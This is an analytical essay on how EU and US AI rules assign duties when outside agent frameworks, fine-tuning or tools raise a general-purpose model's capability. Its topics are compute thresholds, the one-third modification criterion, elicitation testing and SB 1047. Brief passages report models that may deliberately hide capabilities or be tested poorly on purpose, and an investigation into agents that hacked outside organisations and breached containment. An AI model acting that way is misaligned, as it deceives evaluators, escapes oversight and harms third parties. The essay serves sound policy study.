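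The compute threshold is a fixed number, but it is meant to identify models that are advanced relative to others. A model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP may have been among the most advanced in 2023 and be ordinary now, but it remains above the threshold. Its developer has to ask for an exemption, and the Commission has said it will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, along with its actual and forecast test scores.

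### How a regulator might measure the line

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) proposed combining several benchmarks into one measure of capability. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) published it that October with five other outside studies. Officials would pick a reference model on the border of the high-impact category, and any model with an equal or higher combined score would count as having high-impact capabilities.

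Hobbhahn and colleagues tried the method on 33 models. They used four tests: MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects; GPQA-diamond, whose questions can take an expert over half an hour; the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics test; and HumanEval, a programming test. To get a model's combined score, they wrote each result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplied it by a weight, added up the four products and subtracted 5.25. The weights were 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH and 1.98 for HumanEval.

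With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the illustrative reference model, the threshold was 0.99. Mistral Large, a French model, fell just short at 0.94. A GPQA-diamond result two percentage points higher would have raised its score by about 0.065, enough to cross the threshold. Small changes in how a tester runs a model can produce differences of that size.

The researchers also tested the ranking by adding random errors to the results. With a typical error of five percentage points, the new ranking agreed closely with the original, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 1 means an identical order. This is reassuring about the method as a whole, but much less so for a company whose model is near the threshold, because the model's legal status could change if it swapped places with the one next to it.

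A poor test setup can badly mislead a regulator. In one exercise, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of its text allowance before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues recognised the fault and described the exercise as a proof of concept. A regulator who relied on the result would have ranked a strong model below some very weak ones, and anyone could then have raised the model's measured capability by giving it a larger allowance, without any new scaffold.

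Under the proposal, every model would use the same simple scaffold in agent tests, with tools for running commands and Python code and for editing files. The scaffold need not be the best available, because the aim is to compare models rather than to find the most each can do. But it should not fall too far behind current practice, so officials would review it every six months, along with the tests and the threshold.

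Under this system, the framework built for M would not immediately change M's status. If the framework became popular, officials might include something like it in the next standard scaffold and test the reference model with it too. M would enter the category only if it gained enough to catch up with the reference model. Developers would get a stable rule and some notice of changes. But the official score would never reflect a framework that suited M unusually well, even if thousands of people used it.

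The proposal's cheaper screening steps make this more likely. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would not be assumed to have high-impact capabilities, and testers would stop there. That saves money, but a scaffold can turn a model with mediocre exam results into a useful agent, and testing would end before anyone checked for this. The percentages are illustrative, so a regulator could set them lower.

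Developers would also have a reason to get poor results on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect the damage to a developer's reputation to discourage this, and they propose using the regulator's result if it is much better than the developer's with the same methods. They don't claim that their method settles whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk category, a question they left outside the scope of their report.

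### Strangers, rivals and downloaded weights

The most common complaint about this view is that a developer's legal position would depend on strangers, but to some extent it already does. Thousands of businesses can decide to use a model, and Annex XIII makes their number relevant to its status. Another Joint Research Centre study goes further, proposing that large-scale use alone can make even a less advanced model a potential source of harm to society, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*.

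However, a company usually wants more customers, earns money from them and can anticipate them, while it may get nothing from someone else's framework except extra duties. The better reply is that designation takes effect only from the day the developer learns of it. The developer may face unexpected duties, but the Commission does not punish it for other people's work.

The EU's duties also suit late classification better than duties under the American laws, many of which must be met at release. Under the guidelines, the developer of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. M's developer could start in July by testing M with the framework, and the results would still be useful. The developer could not plan for the expense as confidently as under a pure compute rule, and this might be a serious burden for a small company.

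A rival might also build a scaffold to trigger the stricter duties for a competitor's model, M. This would be hard in the EU, where the line is relative to the most advanced models. A scaffold that worked equally well for all models would raise the line along with M. One that worked only for M would have to bring it level with the most advanced models, so the rival would have paid to make a competitor's product much better. Even then, the Commission could decline to designate M if the gain depended on tuning the scaffold to the test questions. Triggering the duties would be much easier under a fixed line with automatic effect, because a small gain would be enough for a model just below the line, and the duties would apply without anyone exercising judgement.

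Downloaded weights are a harder problem. The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but if M were open-weight, anyone who had already downloaded it would still have both M and the framework after designation. Some duties would also make little sense, such as protecting public weights from theft.

Designation would still help. Developers of free and open-source models lose their exemption from some of the Act's documentation rules if the model has systemic risk. M's developer would have to prepare technical documentation, study what M could do with the framework and report serious incidents. Businesses that use M would learn more about it, and the developer would have to think harder before releasing a stronger version. But these measures mostly improve information about the danger. For open weights, a rule that applies only once measured capability has risen will often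 take effect after the best chance to prevent harm has passed.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It lists them as requests for information, access to models for evaluation, orders to reduce risk, fines, and restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that officials can evaluate a model before its release. The Commission's AI Office, which handles enforcement, prefers to start with technical discussions with companies and use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

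The EU has limited capacity to enforce the AI Act. The unit responsible had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In October, Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* described criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

A shortage of staff affects designation more than it affects the compute rule. A developer whose model is above 10^25 FLOP has to count its own compute, notify the Commission and prove any exception, while officials have to notice a model below that threshold, test it and justify a decision. Scaffolds multiply the work, since 50 models and ten popular frameworks make 500 combinations. Nobody needs to test them all if the capability threshold is set relative to the leading models, because most models are too far behind for a scaffold to help them catch up.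 The Commission can also rely on results from universities, companies and government testing bodies, although it would need to repeat the decisive ones.

Alerts from the scientific panel should help with this, but the panel is new. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), it was appointed in June 2026, and on November 23 its members were still working out the scope of their first projects on evaluations, cyber risk and other subjects.

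They already had more urgent work. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. The panel contributed to the AI Office's questions to the companies, which covered every case in which a model had breached containment and what the companies had changed since. These enquiries concern incidents at the developers themselves. They will show how well the Commission can obtain information from a large company, but not how it would treat a model like M, whose developer may know less about the framework than the people using it.

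The compute threshold has also been under review for more than a year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on local companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that a package of changes to EU digital law was a missed chance to raise the threshold (Euronews, 2025).

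An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed the review among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months and reported that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The official text still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP at the end of July.

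These two pieces of work affect each other. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, for example, models between the old and new figures would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Outside scaffolds might then make some of them as capable as the leading models, and the Commission would have to designate them to cover them. The criteria for designation mention "the tools it has access to" but don't specify whose tools count.

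## The view that whoever adds the capability should carry the duties

On this view, Model M's developer, the framework's builders and any companies that sell the two together are each responsible for their own part. Model M's developer keeps the status it had at release, and any new duties fall on whoever added the capability.

### The party that made the change

A company that turns a general model into an agent for finding security flaws chooses the agent's purpose, tools and customers. It earns the revenue and can test the finished agent before selling it. The model's developer could test the agent only after learning that it exists and rebuilding it, probably without the company's code or data.

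Duties also affect how careful people are. If M's developer were held responsible for every dangerous agent built on it, the companies building the agents would have less reason to make them safe. The developer might protect itself by forbidding most changes to M. Williams and colleagues warn that rules aimed only at original developers could stifle useful work in this way. They add that such rules might leave a regulator with no power to act against an outsider who had made a model dangerous.

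In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg give an example from EU law. An organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech and releases a chatbot that is much riskier than the original. If only the original developer could be a provider, nobody would have to assess the new risk, because the developer did not do the fine-tuning and the chatbot would not come under the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems.

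The argument is weaker when the outsider knows little about the model. A builder with hosted access can see M's replies but not its weights or training data, and cannot retrain M to refuse dangerous requests. Hacker and Holweg themselves want original developers to deal with risks that come with the model, because one company can usually do this more cheaply than a thousand of its customers. So the case for moving duties to outsiders is strongest where the outsider's own work creates the risk.

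### The EU's one-third criterion

The EU has partly adopted this view for people who change a model's weights. Recital 97 of the AI Act recognises that people may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models into new ones, but the Act doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. In its guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that a downstream modifier becomes a provider only by making a "significant change" to how general the model is, what it can do or how much systemic risk it poses.

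That is hard to check, so the Commission added a numerical guide, the one-third criterion. A modifier becomes the provider of a new model when the training compute for the modification exceeds a third of the original model's. (The criterion is in paragraph 63 of the guidelines, though other paragraphs cite it as paragraph 60.) The threshold is relative because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed threshold could cover a fine-tuning job on a large model but not the same job on a small one.

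The Commission's reasoning is close to the argument above. It expects a model modified with this much compute to differ significantly from the original. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission also thinks its developer "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification will change the risk.

The criterion applies only to outsiders. Work that a developer does on its own model, or has someone do on its behalf, is part of the same model's life cycle. This should make it harder for a developer to escape its duties by giving the fine-tuning to a subsidiary, which Williams and colleagues identify as a possible loophole. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, the Commission decides case by case who made the modification, and control over the weights may be an important factor. For example, a bank that supplies the data but never holds the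 weights might not count as the modifier.

### Working out who crosses the line

For a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, the threshold for modifications is 10^25 FLOP, so an outside firm that modifies it using 1.1×10^25 FLOP becomes the provider of the modified version. Because the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities. The firm must notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties for systemic-risk models.

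A modified model can fall under the systemic-risk presumption even when the original was below the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and an outside firm adds 3.1×10^24. The firm becomes a provider because it has passed the threshold for modifiers, which is 3×10^24 for this model. The Commission's section on modifiers discusses the stricter duties only for originals that are already systemic-risk models, which this one is not. But under the annex on counting compute, the compute used to train existing weights counts toward the total for a model built from them. The modified model's total is therefore 1.21×10^25 FLOP, which is enough for the presumption.

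The firm would then carry the stricter duties, as the modified model's provider. The original developer's model is still at 9×10^24 and keeps its ordinary status. The European Commission gives no such worked example, but this result follows from reading the two rules together.

A modification exactly at the one-third threshold brings total compute to four-thirds of the original. That total exceeds 10^25 FLOP whenever the original used more than 7.5×10^24. M used 8×10^24, so anyone who fine-tuned M enough to become a provider would also have a model presumed to pose systemic risk. The table compares M with some other cases.

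| Original model (FLOP) | Added by an outsider | One-third line | Combined total | Does the outsider become a provider under the criterion? | Stricter duties for the outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10^25 | 5×10^24 | 10^25 | 3.5×10^25 | No | No |
| 3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 | 10^25 | 4.1×10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| 9×10^24 | 3.1×10^24 | 3×10^24 | 1.21×10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| 6×10^24 | 2.1×10^24 | 2×10^24 | 8.1×10^24 | Yes | No |
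| 8×10^24 (M) | 2.5×10^24 | 2.67×10^24 | 1.05×10^25 | No | No |
| 8×10^24 (M) | A scaffold only | 2.67×10^24 | 8×10^24 | No | No |

The fifth row shows a gap. Adding 2.5×10^24 FLOP to M takes the total past 10^25, but it is less than a third of M's compute, so the criterion does not make the modifier a provider. Hacker and Holweg report that an earlier draft of the guidelines would have covered this case, because it also made a modifier a provider when the combined compute first exceeded 10^25 FLOP. They supported that rule because it would stop companies from splitting the work to avoid the stricter duties. The section on modifiers in the final guidelines doesn't contain the rule.

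One realistic worry is that firms will split a large modification between them. If one firm adds 2.5×10^24 FLOP to M and a second adds the same amount to the result, the total reaches 1.3×10^25 FLOP, but neither firm has passed the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Commission has not specified whether several small modifications by one firm are added together, and advises firms to keep a running count.

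The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are within 30% of the true value. In the 9×10^24 example, the firm exceeded the threshold by only about 3%, so an acceptable estimate could have put it above or below.

### When the original compute is secret

Many modifiers will not know how much compute the developer used. If they cannot be expected to know it and cannot estimate it, the European Commission uses a fixed threshold instead of one based on the developer's compute. If the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24. For other general-purpose models it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^22, because the Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough guide to what counts as a general-purpose model.

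These fallback thresholds can be much stricter than the normal rule. An ordinary fine-tune of the 9×10^24 FLOP model might use 1% of its compute, or 9×10^22 FLOP. That is far below the normal threshold of 3×10^24 but nearly three times the fallback threshold. The modifier could therefore become a provider only because the developer had kept the model's training compute secret.

This should not happen often with open models. If the developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens, a modifier can use them to estimate the compute. It is a bigger risk when a developer publishes the weights but says little about the training data.

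### What the new provider owes

A modifier who becomes a provider has to cover only the modification in the technical documentation, and only the data used for it in the copyright policy and the public summary of training data. This limit makes sense because the modifier may know nothing about the original training data. A modifier from outside the EU may also need to appoint a representative there.

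The Commission does not repeat this limit for systemic-risk models. It requires the modifier to meet the obligations of those models' providers, which include testing the model and reducing large-scale risks. In practice, the modifier could hardly test the modification separately from the original model, since any dangerous ability would come from the original and new training together. The modifier would need a good deal of help from the original developer.

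Few modifiers are affected so far. The European Commission describes provider status for modifiers as exceptional in its answers to common questions, and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking in its guidelines. The criterion could matter more as companies use more compute in the later stages of training. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that these stages may have taken 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1 model. An outsider who used that share on somebody else's base model would use two-thirds of the compute that went into the base model, twice what the criterion requires.

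Below the threshold, it is unclear who is responsible for the changes. Orrick reads the Commission's silence as suggesting that the original developer remains responsible for a model that someone else has modified, which would be the opposite of the view in this section. The guidelines also allow another reading, because they count only the developer's own later work as part of the same model and treat changes by others separately.

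Orrick advises developers to protect themselves by contract. They could require modifiers to report changes, allow audits and pay any fines they cause. This is feasible for a company with a few hundred commercial customers but much harder for an open-weight developer, which may lose its exemption from some of the Act's documentation rules if its licence restricts modification. The Commission does, however, allow proportionate safety terms.

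A more basic weakness is that compute is a poor measure of what a modification does. Williams and colleagues point out that a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. A law could instead use a cost threshold, as in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but a cheap and dangerous fine-tune would fall below that too.

### Whether the test could reach a scaffold

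The one-third criterion misses scaffolds, however much they improve a model, because they use no training compute. But the criterion is only "indicative", and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. The Commission regards fine-tuning as one way to modify a model among others. A lawyer could argue that a framework that takes M from 60 to 74 has significantly changed its capabilities, and that the amount of compute is irrelevant.

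The arguments on the other side are better. The test concerns a modified model, and M's weights are the same as before. The guidelines also cover companies that build a model into a system separately, as providers of the system. Finally, a provider has to place a model on the market, and the framework group has published only code. A court would have to read the word "model" very broadly to make the group the provider of one.

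Hacker and Holweg want a broader test that keeps the one-third criterion but adds "consequence scanning", a structured search for serious risks that a change could introduce. If the search found a major risk, whoever made the change would become a provider, even if the change used little or no compute. Letting a model look up documents in an ordinary company archive would not normally make someone a provider, but letting it draw on the files of a nuclear oversight agency might, and so might giving it a standing instruction to produce hate speech.

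Under Hacker and Holweg's test, the result for M's framework would depend on what the extra 14 points represent. Nobody would gain a new status if M had become better at filling in spreadsheets, but whoever added the framework might become a provider if M could now help an amateur make a pathogen. This test fits the purpose of the stricter rules better than counting compute does. But every builder would have to judge the consequences of its own work, including the builders with the most to lose from an honest answer. Hacker and Holweg also leave most ordinary accidents to compensation law, and would apply model rules to document-search systems only where the possible harm was catastrophic.

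A company that sells M inside a product might also become M's provider by putting its own name on the model. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that does this with someone else's general-purpose model should count as the provider, because it presents itself as responsible for the model. A company called Acme would qualify if it named the model "AcmeGPT", but not if it named it "UnicornGPT". This rule might give a regulator someone to hold responsible, but it applies whether or not the company made M more capable.

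### What system builders owe instead

Under the EU's rules, a company that builds M and the framework into a product is normally the provider of an AI system. Its basic duties are to ensure that people know when they are dealing with AI and to mark content that AI has generated or altered (Slaughter and May, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). These rules took effect on August 2, 2026, and don't require anyone to measure what the system can do.

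The heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, which are defined mainly by their purpose. They include systems for listed purposes in eight areas, such as employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and some safety parts of regulated products. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation, arrange for human oversight and put the system through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements.

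Article 25 of the AI Act can transfer these duties to another company. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already in use, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate with the new provider, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

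A substantial modification is a change that was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE concludes this is likely to be a substantial modification, so the retailer would become the provider and need a new assessment.

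CERRE lists fine-tuning, external tools, agent scaffolding and new instructions that unlock capabilities among the changes that may alter a high-risk system's risks. If the retailer added M's framework to its recruitment system so that the system could search the web and contact candidates by itself, the retailer might well become the provider without changing the model's weights. EU law can therefore hold somebody responsible for a scaffold, but only when that person adds it to a system with a regulated purpose.

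The result depends heavily on the first assessment, because the more future changes a vendor describes there, the fewer count as unforeseen. General-purpose assistants have no such assessment, so there is nothing to compare the modified version with. CERRE asks the Commission for guidance on this and suggests that it consider periodic checks for many small updates that together amount to a substantial modification.

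Agents make the question of purpose harder. Suppose a company gives all its staff a general assistant built from M and the framework. A manager asks it to fill a vacancy, and it collects CVs and ranks the candidates without being told to do either. Nobody chose to deploy it for recruitment. CERRE considers the rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to such cases and leaves open who should be responsible.

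Hacker and Holweg take a stricter view of a simpler case, arguing that a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system as soon as its personnel department runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening, even if people check the results. CERRE finds the position less clear when staff use an assistant only to summarise or compare applications, and fears that a low threshold would turn a great many ordinary users into providers. Slaughter and May see "a degree of legal fiction" in treating a user as a provider, because many of a provider's duties assume knowledge or control that the user may not have.

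Most of this does not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "AI Omnibus", postponed the high-risk rules. CERRE, writing after lawmakers had agreed the text but before they formally adopted it, gave the new dates as late 2027 or 2028. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of the Act under which fewer of the Act's rules apply. Slaughter and May, writing in September 2026 after these changes, still list the same three ways to become a provider under Article 25. They also report that the technical standards and much of the guidance are missing.

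Even when the rules apply, they will not assign duties according to who added capability to M, as this view requires. A firm that uses M at its original score of 60 to rank job applicants will have heavy duties, while a firm that sells M with the framework as a general agent, scoring 74, may only have to disclose the use of AI. The high-risk rules are meant to protect people from bad decisions in sensitive settings, not to detect whether a product has acquired a dangerous general capability.

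### Rules for downstream developers

Williams and colleagues set out three options, which can be combined: regulate the people who modify models or build scaffolds, require original developers to reduce the risks of modification, or pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law.

They see advantages in regulating outsiders directly. A regulator could step in when someone made a dangerous change, and well-meaning builders would know what was expected of them. Light duties such as registration would also help officials see who was making which changes.

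Their main worry is the number and variety of builders. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of the year. Builders range from students to multinational companies, and some are criminals. Compliance costs weigh most on small firms, which might leave the market or ignore the rules if they thought a regulator was unlikely to notice. A larger regime would also spread expert assessors more thinly, which could lower the quality of safety work.

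Williams and colleagues therefore sketch a narrow rule. It would cover an outsider only if the original model was already within the stricter regime and the outsider either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had some other reason to think that their change could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the original developer, a large gain on tasks in dangerous fields, or the use of a lot of compute. Anyone covered would have to register and then show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had dealt with it.

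This rule could reach scaffolds, because gains in capability count as well as compute. But it would not reach M's framework, because M has only ordinary duties and the group would be exempt at the first step. Williams and colleagues chose this limit to avoid extending regulation to models that would otherwise escape it, although they accept that a less advanced model could in theory become dangerous after enough improvement. If M had already been in the stricter category, the same framework might have brought the group within the rule.

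### How aviation and medicine handle modifications

Other industries make modifiers prove that their changes are safe, and Williams and colleagues describe two of them. In the US and the EU, nobody can use an aircraft commercially without a type certificate, which shows that the design meets safety rules. A company that wants to modify a certified aircraft, for example by fitting new wingtips to save fuel, needs a supplemental type certificate. It has to test both the new part and the change's effect on the whole aircraft. Regulators treat minor changes more lightly, but may require a new type certificate for a fundamental redesign.

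Medicines follow a similar pattern. A company that makes a generic drug must show that it is equivalent to the original, including that it has the same active ingredient, form and strength. In the EU and the UK, a company can make minor changes to a licensed medicine by notifying the regulator, but it needs approval before making a major change that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness.

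The aviation rule suits scaffolds better, because it covers a part added to an unchanged original. A regulator could require whoever adds the framework to M to test the two together, and could ask for more evidence when the gain in capability is larger. M's developer would not have to repeat its own testing for each new framework, just as an aircraft manufacturer does not have to repeat its certification when somebody else designs a new wingtip.

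Aviation authorities approve the original aircraft, so they have a baseline for judging a modification, whereas M's developer did not need anyone's approval to release M. Aviation authorities can also ground an uncertified aircraft. If M's weights are public, a regulator has no similar way to stop people from running M with the framework on their own computers. The aviation rule works largely because authorities control which aircraft may fly, so the closest equivalent for AI would be a duty on companies that offer the combination to customers.

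Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance now, and think that any regulation of original developers should require them to consider likely modifications. They would have governments watch for harm from modified models and be ready to regulate some outsiders directly if the other measures proved inadequate. Their conclusion is more cautious than the view in this section because the original developer still carries some of the responsibility.

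### Applying the view to Model M

The argument applies poorly to the volunteers who wrote M's framework. They chose to write it, but they may earn nothing from it and have no money for expert testing. If the framework works with 40 models, they would have to test it with all of them, including models released after they stopped working on it. A duty that only a company could meet might lead them to publish anonymously.

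The argument is much stronger for companies that sell M with the framework. They chose the combination, profit from it and control who can use it. A regulator could require them to test it for dangerous capabilities, limit risky uses and report serious incidents. If 200 companies sold much the same product, they would waste effort by all running the same tests, but they could share the results or pay one specialist to do the testing.

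Liability law may make whoever adds the capability responsible anyway. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2026, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act should also count as a new manufacturer. The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data, but not many other harms.

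They also propose a way to decide who caused a harm. Investigators would run the original model many times under the same conditions. If it did not produce the harmful result in a statistically significant number of runs, the modification must be the cause and the modifier alone should pay. If it did, the developer would be liable, sharing that liability with the modifier if both had contributed.

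This test works well for a fine-tune that teaches a model something false, but it is less convincing for M. Suppose M almost never completes a certain attack by itself but often does so with the framework. Under the test, all the blame would fall on the framework's side. Yet a weaker model might almost never complete the attack even with the framework. A second test that kept the framework and replaced M would then show that M was necessary too, so neither party produced the dangerous capability alone.

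This view is hardest to apply when nobody sells the combined system. A person can download M and the framework, combine them at home and use them for a crime. That person added the capability to M but is the least likely to register, run tests or report an incident. If the framework was also published anonymously, M's developer may be the only party a regulator can find before the crime. The Commission could still designate M, but that would put the duties back on the developer, which this view is meant to spare.

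## The view that developers should account for outside improvements in advance

Under the fourth view, the developer would work out before release how much outsiders could plausibly improve M and classify it on that basis, instead of relying on whoever later combines M with a framework. If the developer tried M with a good agent framework and it scored 72, M would enter the stricter category before anyone outside the company could use it. If an outsider's framework raised the score to 74 three months later, M's category would stay the same.

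### Why look ahead

A developer has the most options before release. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, give access to a few vetted customers first, or decide not to publish the weights. If a rule applies only after the measured score rises, the weights may already be public by then.

Accounting for outside improvements in advance also makes a model's status more stable. The developer can budget for the stricter duties before it commits to a release date, and its customers are less likely to find that a model they depend on has changed category. The developer gains nothing by testing with a poor scaffold, because the law classifies the model by what it would have achieved with a good one.

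Lowering the regulatory threshold would not replace testing with a good scaffold, because models differ in how much they gain from outside frameworks. If every model gained 14 points, lawmakers could lower the threshold from 70 to 56 and test every model with a basic scaffold. But of two models that score 60 on that test, one may use tools well and reach 74 with a good scaffold, while the other loses track of long jobs and reaches 62. The lower threshold would cover both, and only a test with a good scaffold would show that just the first exceeds 70.

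That kind of test is expensive, and a developer would have to pay for it just to find out which category its model was in. Some models would also enter the stricter category because of improvements that nobody ever made.

### The EU's testing rules

The EU has put much of this view into a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can also show compliance in other ways. The relevant part of the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only systemic-risk models. Companies that sign it agree to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, "other software into which the model may be integrated" and the computing resources available when the model runs.

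Appendix 3.2 requires companies to test with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", using techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that a model deliberately hides what it can do. For example, testers can adapt the scaffold, tools and computing used during the test, fine-tune the model, or write better prompts.

It also sets two minimum standards, one of which concerns people who want to do harm. Testers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". If the scenario is an attack by a criminal group with several skilled programmers, the testers should be able to get as much out of the model as that group could. Using publicly available frameworks may not be enough, because the group could write its own.

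The other standard, for ordinary use, requires testers to "match the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)". They work this out from products "planned or considered for the model" and those "currently used for similar models". Products built on similar models count only if the company knows about them and "cannot exclude a similar use of their model". The chapter also requires the company to gather information about the risk, which makes it harder to avoid learning about such products, and suggests using market analysis and forecasts of general trends.

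Before release, the company must explain to the Commission's AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable, and list "the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification" would fail. The company could write, for example, that its assessment assumes no public framework can keep the model working on a cyberattack for more than a day without help. If such a framework appeared, the company would have to update its report.

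These rules would not help to classify M, because they apply only once a model is in the systemic-risk category. The EU requires developers to look ahead when they assess risk, but generally not when they decide a model's status. Extending the rules to models outside that category would be a big step. The chapter treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for preparing and running most evaluations, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply.

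### What the companies' own frameworks say

The largest developers also publish frameworks for managing severe risks. These were originally voluntary, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for the EU, California and New York rules, and SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow the framework it publishes.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closest to this view. It calls for tests that approximate what a determined attacker could get from the model, using the best available scaffolds, and also fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights. The blog ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI treats "any one-time capability elicitation" as a lower bound. OpenAI therefore accepts that later users may get more out of a model than its testers did.

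OpenAI applied this framework to its Astra model in September 2026 and classified the model by what it could do with tools. *Path to Astra* placed it at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity because "with the right tools and access" it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The framework's wording may soon change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting it.

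Anthropic has moved away from detailed testing rules. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company once set aside 1% of compute for elicitation, but in October 2024 it replaced this with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries. It also began scheduling full assessments after six months of accumulated model improvements instead of three, because the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones.

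Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The main text of version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, has no specific rule on scaffolds or elicitation. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. A report could consider a framework that outsiders had published since the last one, but the policy doesn't require this. The policy requires an analysis between reports only when Anthropic publicly releases a significantly more capable model or internally uses one that poses significantly greater risks, not when outsiders publish a framework.

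The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was closer to OpenAI's. The company said it aimed to test models with suitable scaffolding so that the results would also reflect the systems people were likely to build with them.

All three companies have signed the EU's code, so they have agreed to its elicitation rules whatever their own frameworks say. This matters most for Anthropic, whose own policy now has the least detail on the subject. A company can also rewrite its framework within months, so these frameworks are a poor basis for a legal category.

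### How SB 1047 divided responsibility

In 2024, California's legislature approved SB 1047, a bill based on this view that covered the most expensive AI models. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September.

Under an early draft, expected modifications would have affected which developers had the full duties. A developer could avoid most of these duties by determining that its model had no "hazardous capability", such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, such a capability counted even if it would appear only after fine-tuning and other changes made after training.

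Lawmakers later dropped that test and had to decide how much an outsider could change a model before the original developer stopped being responsible for it. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, quotes an amendment that set the limit at 25% of the original model's training compute. The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) used fixed amounts instead.

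Under the final text, a "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. An outsider who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. If the fine-tuning fell short of either threshold, the altered version was generally a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to take it into account. Derivatives also included unmodified copies, copies changed in ways other than fine-tuning, and any copy "combined with other software", so a covered model running inside someone else's agent framework was a derivative too.

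The table applies these definitions to a covered model, assuming that computing costs $1 million per 10^24 operations.

| What an outsider does | What the result is | Who has a developer's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares an unmodified copy | Derivative | Original developer |
| Adds a scaffold or tools | Derivative | Original developer |
| Fine-tunes with 2×10^25 operations ($20 million) | Derivative | Original developer |
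| Fine-tunes with 4×10^25 operations ($40 million) | New covered model | The outsider, for the new model |

The original developer's main duties towards derivatives came before release. It had to write a testing procedure that covered the model and its derivatives, and explain how the procedure assessed later modifications. The bill counted giving the model tools as a modification. The developer then had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing mass casualties or similarly grave harm. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause such harm.

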